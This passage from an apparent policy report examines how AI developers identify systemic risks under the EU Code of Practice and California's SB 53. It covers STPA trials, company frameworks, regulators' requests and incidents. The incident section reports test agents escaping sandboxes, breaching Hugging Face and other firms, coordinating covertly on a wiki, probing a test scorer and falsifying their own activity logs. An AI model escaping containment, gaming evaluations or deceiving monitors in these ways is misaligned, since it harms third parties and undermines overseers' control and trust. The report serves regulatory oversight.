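Some researchers are trying to automate part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a hazard-analysis tool that uses large language models. The paper identifies hazards including two outputs silently attributed to different model versions and a report released with unresolved errors. A company that automated its search for risks would need to guard against both, because either would undermine the record that makes STPA useful.

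### Google's experience

The best-known trial concerned reliability, not AI safety. Mylius cites a 2021 Google report by Tim Falzone and John Thomas on a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for the amount of work, but they judged it in hindsight, and Thomas helped develop STPA.

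Falzone and Sloss later reported that Google had analysed some of its most complex systems, spending "engineer-weeks" on each and finding hundreds of scenarios in total. The pilot took about five engineer-months if its two engineers worked half-time. The later analyses may have been quicker because Google had gained experience, or because they covered less.

One of Google's examples shows the kind of fault that STPA is good at finding. A program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. In 2021, it received a figure that was far too low for an important service and scheduled a large cut. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was notified, and the cut caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed, but the feedback to it and to the staff was faulty. Falzone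 and Sloss say engineers often understand feedback less well than the commands a system issues.

Google has found it harder to spread the method. Holthaus recalls in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that participants in a two-day workshop struggled to draw control structures at a useful level of detail. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop turned up. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. When Holthaus wrote, Google was still developing recorded lessons with homework, hoping that people would start an analysis before an expert joined them.

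### A project that went wrong

An STPA can look sound even when it was done poorly. Thomas and Young's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes their audit of a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without getting the results its sponsors expected. They scored the project against SAE J3307, a standard for conducting STPA that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025. The team had not addressed 57 of the standard's 70 items at all, so those scored zero, and no item received full marks.

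The project began before the standard existed, so the low scores are partly unfair. Still, Thomas and Young found that the team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its steps. The engineers were talented but had no formal training in the method, no experienced facilitator and no plan for checking their work. Thomas and Young have a professional interest in blaming the team rather than the method, and their audit does not show that a properly run analysis of the same system would have succeeded.

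The audit is encouraging for regulators in one way, because an outsider with the standard and a company's records could check the company's claim to have used STPA. An expert workshop would be much harder to audit because there is no comparable list of what the experts should have done.

### Limits of the evidence

None of these trials compares STPA with a list-based assessment under controlled conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say that studying the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is probably right, but a company could do more than test the model without using STPA. It could hold a workshop with its lawyers, security staff and outside experts, who might also ask who has the power to restrict a model. A fair comparison would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, have one use STPA and the other the Code's appendices, and compare the hazards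 each found. A better test would also check which team had anticipated later incidents.

The people running the trials also mostly support the method. Dobbe, who had already argued for applying Leveson's ideas to AI, co-wrote the paper with Rismani. Thomas reviewed Mylius's paper, and Mylius commented on the work of Carlucci and colleagues. Such connections are normal in a small field, but no sceptic has yet published a trial.

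Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to checking. That is a reasonable defence, but a single STPA still can't establish that a company has found everything important. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider.

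STPA requires analysts to choose which losses to study first, and this may be its most serious limit for public regulation. Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses from the developer's point of view and concentrated on two, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure. They deliberately left harms to society at a higher level to keep the analysis manageable. A company that made the same choice could carry out STPA very well and learn a lot about protecting its trade secrets but very little about its users' mental health.

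STPA also doesn't rank its results. Carlucci and colleagues declined to prioritise their findings because they had no data on how often anything happened. A company with hundreds of results would still have to decide which scenarios deserved attention, and the long list might distract it from a few very dangerous scenarios.

### STPA as a method for the Code

Measure 2.1 does not prevent signatories from using STPA for open-ended identification. Analysts could use the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 to define losses to the public, which would avoid the narrow choice of losses that Carlucci and colleagues made. Signatories must already describe how their model fits into AI systems, which would give analysts much of the material for a control structure. Signatories could also use the resulting scenarios when the Code later requires them to work out how each systemic risk might materialise.

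STPA fits less well with the final step of Measure 2.1, which keeps only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, because STPA often traces harm to missing feedback, unclear responsibilities or slow procedures. A late referral caused by a waiting list, for example, could happen with a much simpler chatbot. A company that analysed emotional reliance thoroughly might therefore have better grounds for removing it from the list than a company that had held a workshop. The analysis could also support keeping the risk, if the scenarios showed that the harm depended on abilities that simpler chatbots lack. In both cases, the company would have a much fuller record of its reasons to show the AI Office.

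The number of questions grows quickly. A control structure with 20 control actions gives analysts 80 possibilities to consider at the third stage. If they judged half of those unsafe, they would have to look in four places for the causes of each of the 40 unsafe actions, or 160 lines of inquiry in total. They would also need to add control structures for the companion apps. They could not cover every customer's product, but they could choose a few representative ones, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for general-purpose models.

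A company that trains frontier models still seems able to spare the staff time for this. Google's figure of engineer-weeks per analysis is the best available guide, although looking for harm across public health, fundamental rights and society is a larger task than looking for outages in one system. Thomas and Young say the US Air Force took one to two weeks to prepare for and carry out an STPA before test flights of an AI-flown aircraft. A company could reuse much of a control structure for its next model. Skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, but Google's experience suggests that ordinary software engineers would need continuing expert help.

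These trials give some support to the view that the Code's "state of the art" standard requires systematic hazard analysis. Researchers have applied STPA to AI companies and products with little adaptation, so a signatory could no longer easily claim that the method is unsuitable for AI. But the trials have not shown that STPA finds more hazards than a well-run workshop, and the Commission would need stronger evidence before penalising a company for choosing the workshop.

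A signatory could help produce that evidence by running the small pilot Mylius proposes, in which one or two people analyse a single threat model, record the time they spend, and compare their results with the hazards the company had already found. Under the Code, the pilot would be more informative if it started with a loss outside the four specified risks, such as harm to users' mental health, because the company's existing threat models are likely to be least developed there.

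## What companies and regulators have documented

Measure 2.1 lets a signatory look for new risks with STPA or a workshop, so the Code's text doesn't show how companies search in practice. Since August 2025, developers have signed the Code, published frameworks and answered the Commission's first formal questions. But they send the fullest account of their search to the AI Office, and outsiders see only part of it.

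### Who signed the safety chapter

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 22 names, including xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Six were large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM), and two were Mistral AI from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. The rest were less prominent in debates about catastrophic risk: Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission says new signatures may take time to appear, but does not explain the lower total.

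A company on the list has not necessarily accepted the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's FAQ, that chapter is optional for companies that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly among them, since the statement uses their models as examples.

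Meta, the most prominent company not to sign the Code, announced its decision in 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not listed as signatories either. If these companies offer models with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 still applies to them, but they could defend a different way from the Code's of choosing which risks to study.

### Frameworks written for the new rules

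OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for the new rules while keeping their own older policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of a separate framework OpenAI has written under the Code. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Its voluntary commitments page describes the document as Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

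| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Specified risks covered | All four | All four, with AI sabotage alongside loss of control |
| Role in California | The framework required by SB 53 | The framework required by SB 53 |
| Role in the EU | Public summary of a separate framework | "Other regulatory requirements" |
| Older policy the company keeps | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |

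Both companies attribute these documents to the law. In its announcement, Anthropic presents its framework as a response to one of SB 53's key requirements. But the framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list. The most likely reason is the Code, which names manipulation and which Anthropic has signed.

The Code's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge, because OpenAI had included persuasion on an early list of dangers before the Code existed. However, OpenAI cannot drop manipulation as a risk while it relies on the Code.

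Neither company names a risk that clearly falls outside the four named risks in its description of its framework. OpenAI introduces its categories with "including", which leaves room for others. Anthropic adds AI sabotage, but this overlaps with the Code's definition of loss of control, which covers a model that resists changes to its goals. Sabotage is therefore at best a weak example of a risk found through open-ended identification.

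OpenAI uses one document for both sets of rules, and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. Even so, if OpenAI neglected its procedures on manipulation, a claim by the Attorney General that it had broken the law would probably fail, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI presents the document as its California framework only for catastrophic risks "as defined under" the Act.

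When it announced the new framework, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the Code by three months, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

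All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The Code encourages a little more independence. Under Measure 8.1, a company must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and it can be presumed to have done this properly if it follows a set pattern. Part of the pattern is to put an executive, such as a chief risk officer, in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments. That executive must not also be responsible for research or products that may create the risk. The company would still be checking itself, but the executive responsible for a list of candidate risks would not also be responsible for a product that a new entry might delay.

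A signatory's framework must describe how it allocates these responsibilities, so the AI Office may already have the names or job titles that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in public documents.

### Frameworks that followed the Code

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's rules on identifying risks. Its companion, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), compared the same versions of those frameworks with Measure 4.1, which covers risk tiers and other criteria for accepting a risk. The comparison also includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but lists no framework for them.

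| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Framework compared | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

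Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all published their frameworks within about ten weeks of the Commission publishing the Code on 10 July 2025. That timing is not enough to show that the Code influenced what the frameworks contain. Meta published its framework only four days after the Code came out, and it refused to sign the Code.

Companies' existing practices also influenced the Code. When Anthropic explained its decision to sign, it said that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The drafters had also favoured risks that companies could already assess. A company whose list of risks resembles the Code's may therefore have written its list first.

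The Institute's criteria for risk identification include the Code's structured process, the four specified risks, the development of risk scenarios, and open-ended testing under Measure 3.2. Counting this testing as identification could make a company's search for risks look more thorough than it is, because the testing starts from a risk the company has already identified.

The Institute also paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each identified systemic risk. The Code is more flexible about risks outside the four named risks. A company that identified emotional reliance as a risk through its own search, and reasonably chose not to set a capability threshold for it, might comply with the Code but do badly when judged by the paraphrase.

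This comparison is most useful as a record of where companies stood shortly after the Code's obligations began. It used older OpenAI and Anthropic policies that predate the Code, and Anthropic published its compliance framework a month later. Mylius also reviewed frameworks from before the Code, so his findings can't show how any signatory has carried out Measure 2.1 either.

### What companies can keep private

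Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It also exempts a company from publishing a summary of its Model Report if the new model is similarly safe to an earlier one. If that is true of all its models, the company need not publish a summary of its framework either.

The AI Office sees far more than companies publish. Signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of approving them. They also send it Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. EU confidentiality rules protect what the companies send.

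Suppose one company lists emotional reliance on its chatbot as a candidate risk, studies it for a month, and decides that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Another company never thinks of it. If both publish only the high-level results that Measure 10.2 asks for, outsiders can't tell which company considered the risk. So if a company publishes nothing about a fifth risk, readers can't tell from that whether it searched well, or at all.

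A company could remove the doubt by publishing the description of its search for risks that it already has to put in its Model Report. Publishing most candidate risks would do little harm, because knowing that a developer considered emotional reliance doesn't help anyone misuse a model. Secrecy is easier to justify for an entry that describes a new way to attack a power grid, and the company could leave out such entries and say how many it removed.

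The Code also requires companies to keep a changelog explaining how and why they updated their frameworks. If a company adds a fifth risk, the AI Office should be able to see whether the reason was an incident, the company's own search or something else. Without the changelog, outsiders have to guess from publication dates, and Meta's example shows that this is unreliable.

### The Commission's first requests

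The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but at least some requests must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received them.

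Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and another about safety and security. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

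In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the largest companies what safety measures they had in place, how they had used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. Under the Code, outside testing and monitoring are both part of analyzing risks that a company has already identified. A company could answer these questions well without explaining how it had looked for other risks.

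The August requests may still have covered the search. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess that risk. Monitoring also has some bearing on identification, because signatories must take its findings into account when they next compile candidate risks.

In November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

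Her answer is a little surprising given how much signatories must report. The Code requires an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Later reports must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has detected, such as data on near misses. If the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been, either the reports were incomplete or together they did not give a general account, though it isn't clear from Virkkunen's remarks which was the case.

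One of the November questions relates more closely to Measure 2.1. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report from the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. Under the Code, risk assessment includes risk identification, so a complete answer would cover whether the company had revisited its list of candidate risks and what it had added.

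The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Poor monitoring could make a cyberattack or a loss of control more dangerous, even if it isn't listed as a separate risk.

The AI Act may not cover all these events. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Code suggests that it should, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and under Measure 4.2 they may proceed with development, as well as sale, only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the Code can't extend the Act, so a company that hadn't signed the Code would have more room to dispute this.

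When Virkkunen spoke in November, the AI Office was still analysing the August replies. She said that requests for information were the first step, that investigations could follow, and that several US states were already investigating. If the replies prove inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. An evaluation would show what the model can do, but not whether the company had considered a particular danger before release. To find that out, the AI Office would need to ask for the key decisions that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to track.

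### Official signals about other risks

When enforcement began, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including the four named in the Code and "threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The announcement doesn't settle what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means. But a signatory that dropped all fundamental-rights risks from its list, arguing that weaker models also pose them, would have to explain why the Commission had mentioned such risks alongside CBRN and loss of control.

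In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after sexually explicit manipulated images, and possibly images of child abuse, appeared on the platform through its Grok tool. Amendments to the AI Act then banned AI systems that generate such material, effective 2 December 2026. CDT Europe had wanted the Code to name this risk, but the Code's chairs had argued that other laws could better address some of the risks they left out.

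The Grok case partly supports the chairs' position. The EU had another law to use, and in January it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the investigation began after the images had spread. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, must draw on the example of non-consensual intimate images when it lists possible risks, a step meant to identify the problem before release.

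Virkkunen has stayed close to the named list when describing the dangers. In her October interview, which Rhein-Zeitung carried, she said that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons and terrorism were more serious worries for the future. Her emphasis is understandable after a run of cyber incidents, and it gives companies little reason to expect that the first enforcement case will be about a risk they failed to look for.

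Official advice may eventually draw attention to other risks. The AI Act's Advisory Forum brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, and its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. According to Uuk, the Forum discussed AI companions on 16 November 2026 as a possible subject for its work. If the Forum studied companions and the AI Office passed its findings to signatories, the signatories could no longer say they had not thought of emotional reliance.

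The Commission is also drafting a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It is for organisations, such as public bodies, that use certain high-risk AI systems, not for companies looking for systemic risks in their models. Once it is final, those organisations must use it and report the results to a regulator. A similar template for Measure 2.1 could include a space for rejected candidate risks, which would make companies' searches much easier to compare.

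The closest equivalent for model developers is an unofficial example framework based on the Code, written by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models. It covers the four specified risks and includes a process for finding others. A company can borrow its headings, but following the framework gives it no legal protection.

### The AI Office's capacity

To judge a company's search for risks, the AI Office needs staff who can think of dangers the company missed. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

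The chairs also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office. They proposed a unit to do this, and a review of the Code perhaps every two years that could add to the named risks. By November 2026, the Office was at least presenting a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum.

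The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that Professor Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, was joining the AI Office. Mätzler reports the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Abate researches safety and verification and once worked at SRI International, where Rushby is based, so he should already be familiar with the engineers' objection.

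In November, a group of organisations and researchers, including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what AI companies declare. Their examples were computing power, which an outsider can compare with records, and test results, which an outsider can try to reproduce. Even with more staff, a risk that a company considered and quietly dropped would be harder to check, because the company may have declared nothing about it.

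The AI Office now has a tool through which people who work with AI providers can confidentially report possible violations, much as the Code's chairs had asked. An employee who thought her company had removed emotional reliance from its list without good reason could tell the AI Office, which would then know which decision to ask the company about.

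## What incidents show about the lists

Company documents contain little about how developers search for risks, but outsiders can also judge the search by looking at incidents. After a harm occurs, they can ask whether either instrument listed it, whether open-ended identification should have found it, and whether anyone foresaw how it would happen. This section considers three kinds of incident from 2025 and 2026: sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests, and psychological harm to chatbot users.

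Whether a harm falls inside a named category doesn't show how well the company identified it. The regulator supplied the categories, so the company may still have missed the route to a harm that falls inside one. Someone at the company may also have considered a harm outside every category and kept quiet. These cases can't show how often companies' searches fail, because they attracted attention when something went wrong in public, and nobody can count the harms that a good search prevented.

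### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which spread on the social network X. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter by November 2025.

None of the four specified risks covers such images, so xAI could have added them to its list only through the open-ended search. A search that missed them would have been a poor one, because the Code gives them as an example for that search and both the AI Office and CDT Europe had raised them during the drafting.

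But even a careful search could have left the risk off the list. Simple programs for faking nude photographs existed years before Grok, so xAI could argue, on the strict reading of "specific", that the risk did not come from the abilities of the most advanced models. It might also argue that the pictures came from a separate image model that the safety chapter did not cover.

The better argument for keeping the risk is that anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and the result could spread on the same network within minutes. xAI and X belonged to the same group, so analysts studying the whole service would have seen both the editing tool and the network. Analysts studying only the model might have recorded that it could edit photographs without considering how the results could spread.

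Outsiders don't know whether xAI overlooked the risk or considered and removed it. The Commission's Digital Services Act investigation does not settle this, because it concerns how X handled risks on its platform, not whether xAI followed Measure 2.1.

SB 53 took effect while the images were spreading, but it would not have required xAI to plan for them. Making such images is not on the law's list of conduct. A person asks for each image, the harm builds up over many images, and humiliation, however severe, is unlikely to count as serious injury. The images also don't fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

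### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

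Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it did not know whose model was responsible when it announced the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The cause was a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported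 that the evaluations dated back to April, so Anthropic may have taken months to notice some of the breaches.

Both instruments had named the broad subject. The Code lists cyber offence and loss of control, and SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. The companies were also testing whether their models could hack, and the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI had run highly capable models with their filters off, relying on an enclosure that failed to contain them. An evaluation is a safety measure, but it can create a hazard of its own, like the fire-fighting system in Bloomfield and Rushby's example.

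Heidy Khlaaf, whose criticism of AI risk assessment appeared earlier, objected to calling the models "rogue". In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she said such terms lead people to mistake a faulty reward function, on a task the system was directed to do, for autonomy. She added that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. Her correction is useful but goes a little too far, because OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to attack another company.

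How a developer describes the hazard affects what it does next. A developer that sees the hazard as the model's behaviour will train the model differently, while one that sees it as the test arrangement will isolate the model better and watch it more closely. OpenAI promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Most of these changes concern the system around the model.

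OpenAI did not need open-ended identification to list hacking as a risk, but it did need a more specific scenario, in which a cyber evaluation itself caused an attack. The Code's list of risk sources could have prompted this scenario, because it includes poor infrastructure security, weak human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Such interactions mattered in the incident, as Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes many copies of the models sharing what they had found.

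The Code's timing is a weakness here. The full risk assessment is due by a model's release, and a company runs evaluations like this one to prepare it, so a dangerous test can take place before the company has finished identifying what could go wrong.

### Warnings before the break-in

Several people had reason to expect an incident like this. KQED reports that in April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed-off test system after a researcher dared it to try, and did more than the researcher had asked. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. So at least one person at OpenAI had thought about this route to harm, whether or not it ever reached a formal list.

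OpenAI's agents had also shown warning signs. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. In May, agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers think the agents were looking for a way to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI says the agents were doing harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

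An engineer would record the wiki episode as at least a near miss. Agents exchanging messages on someone else's website should have made OpenAI ask what else they could reach. It is less clear when OpenAI understood what was happening. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, but such activity can look minor until someone works out its cause.

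METR's August 2026 report, the most detailed outside account, does not resolve this. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, whereas other accounts describe them as looking for the answers. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but provides little evidence of what OpenAI had anticipated.

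California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but if every major laboratory has identified the challenge, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

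On the public evidence, people inside and outside OpenAI had foreseen that a model might break out of a test. Fewer seem to have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate to do it. A list of named risks would not have led OpenAI to look for that cooperation, but an analysis of who controlled the agents, and what those people could see, might have.

### SB 53's reporting threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

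Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for most of SB 53's categories. The attack matched the conduct on the list of catastrophic risks, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and the models had evaded control. But there is no public sign that it killed or seriously injured anyone, or caused close to $1 billion in damage. The reporting categories for stolen model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury.

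The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. The law excludes evaluations from this category only, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring, and nothing suggests that OpenAI set out to elicit it.

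So one can fairly argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident. The law also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could reply that falsified logs in one test don't demonstrate this. Still, Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its findings. The office may have known more than the public did, but if it didn't, METR's findings were a good reason to reconsider.

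Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He has an interest in defending that bill. But legislators narrowed SB 53's reporting categories in September 2025, so that some applied only after harm had occurred, and this case shows the drawback of that change. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A great deal of evidence about the first widely known attack of this kind became public, but mostly because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers chose to publish it.

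Bonta's lawsuit does not fill that gap. According to CBS News, it relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which are much older and more general than SB 53. A court could find that OpenAI endangered the public without deciding whether the company had identified catastrophic risks properly.

### Psychological harm to chatbot users

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide that April. OpenAI denies responsibility. The boy died before the Code was final and before SB 53 became law, so neither could have required a report of his death, but a search for risks should consider this kind of harm.

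OpenAI's data suggest how many people might be vulnerable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents roughly 1.2 million people.

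These numbers show that OpenAI could study the problem. In the same post, the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The numbers do not establish that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because people already in distress also use chatbots, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

That promise is good evidence that a missing entry on a public list does not mean a company has ignored the risk. OpenAI does not name emotional reliance as a risk when describing its Frontier Governance Framework, yet it had begun to test for it. But the promise came two months after the lawsuit, so it doesn't show that a systematic search found the risk before people complained of harm. It also doesn't show that OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a systemic risk, for which the Code would require scenarios, acceptance criteria and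 reports to the AI Office.

The Code's open-ended search should at least have identified psychological harm as a possible systemic risk, but SB 53 would not have prompted anyone to consider it. Even if a chatbot contributed to more than 50 deaths, they would probably not arise from a single incident, as SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk. A single death would not count as a critical safety incident either, unless it resulted from loss of control or from interference with the model's weights.

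### What is known about incident reports

Some reports to the AI Office are public knowledge. On 23 July 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face attack, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. That was three days after OpenAI says it discovered the attack, and within the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials later said both companies had told them about their incidents before the public knew. It isn't clear whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report or simply briefed them.

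Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. Küsters thinks it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future incidents may not be. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a Commission official has argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's view makes sense, because a test that reaches another company's live systems is no longer confined to the laboratory. The case for the exemption is also weaker because one of the two models that CBS News describes had already been released.

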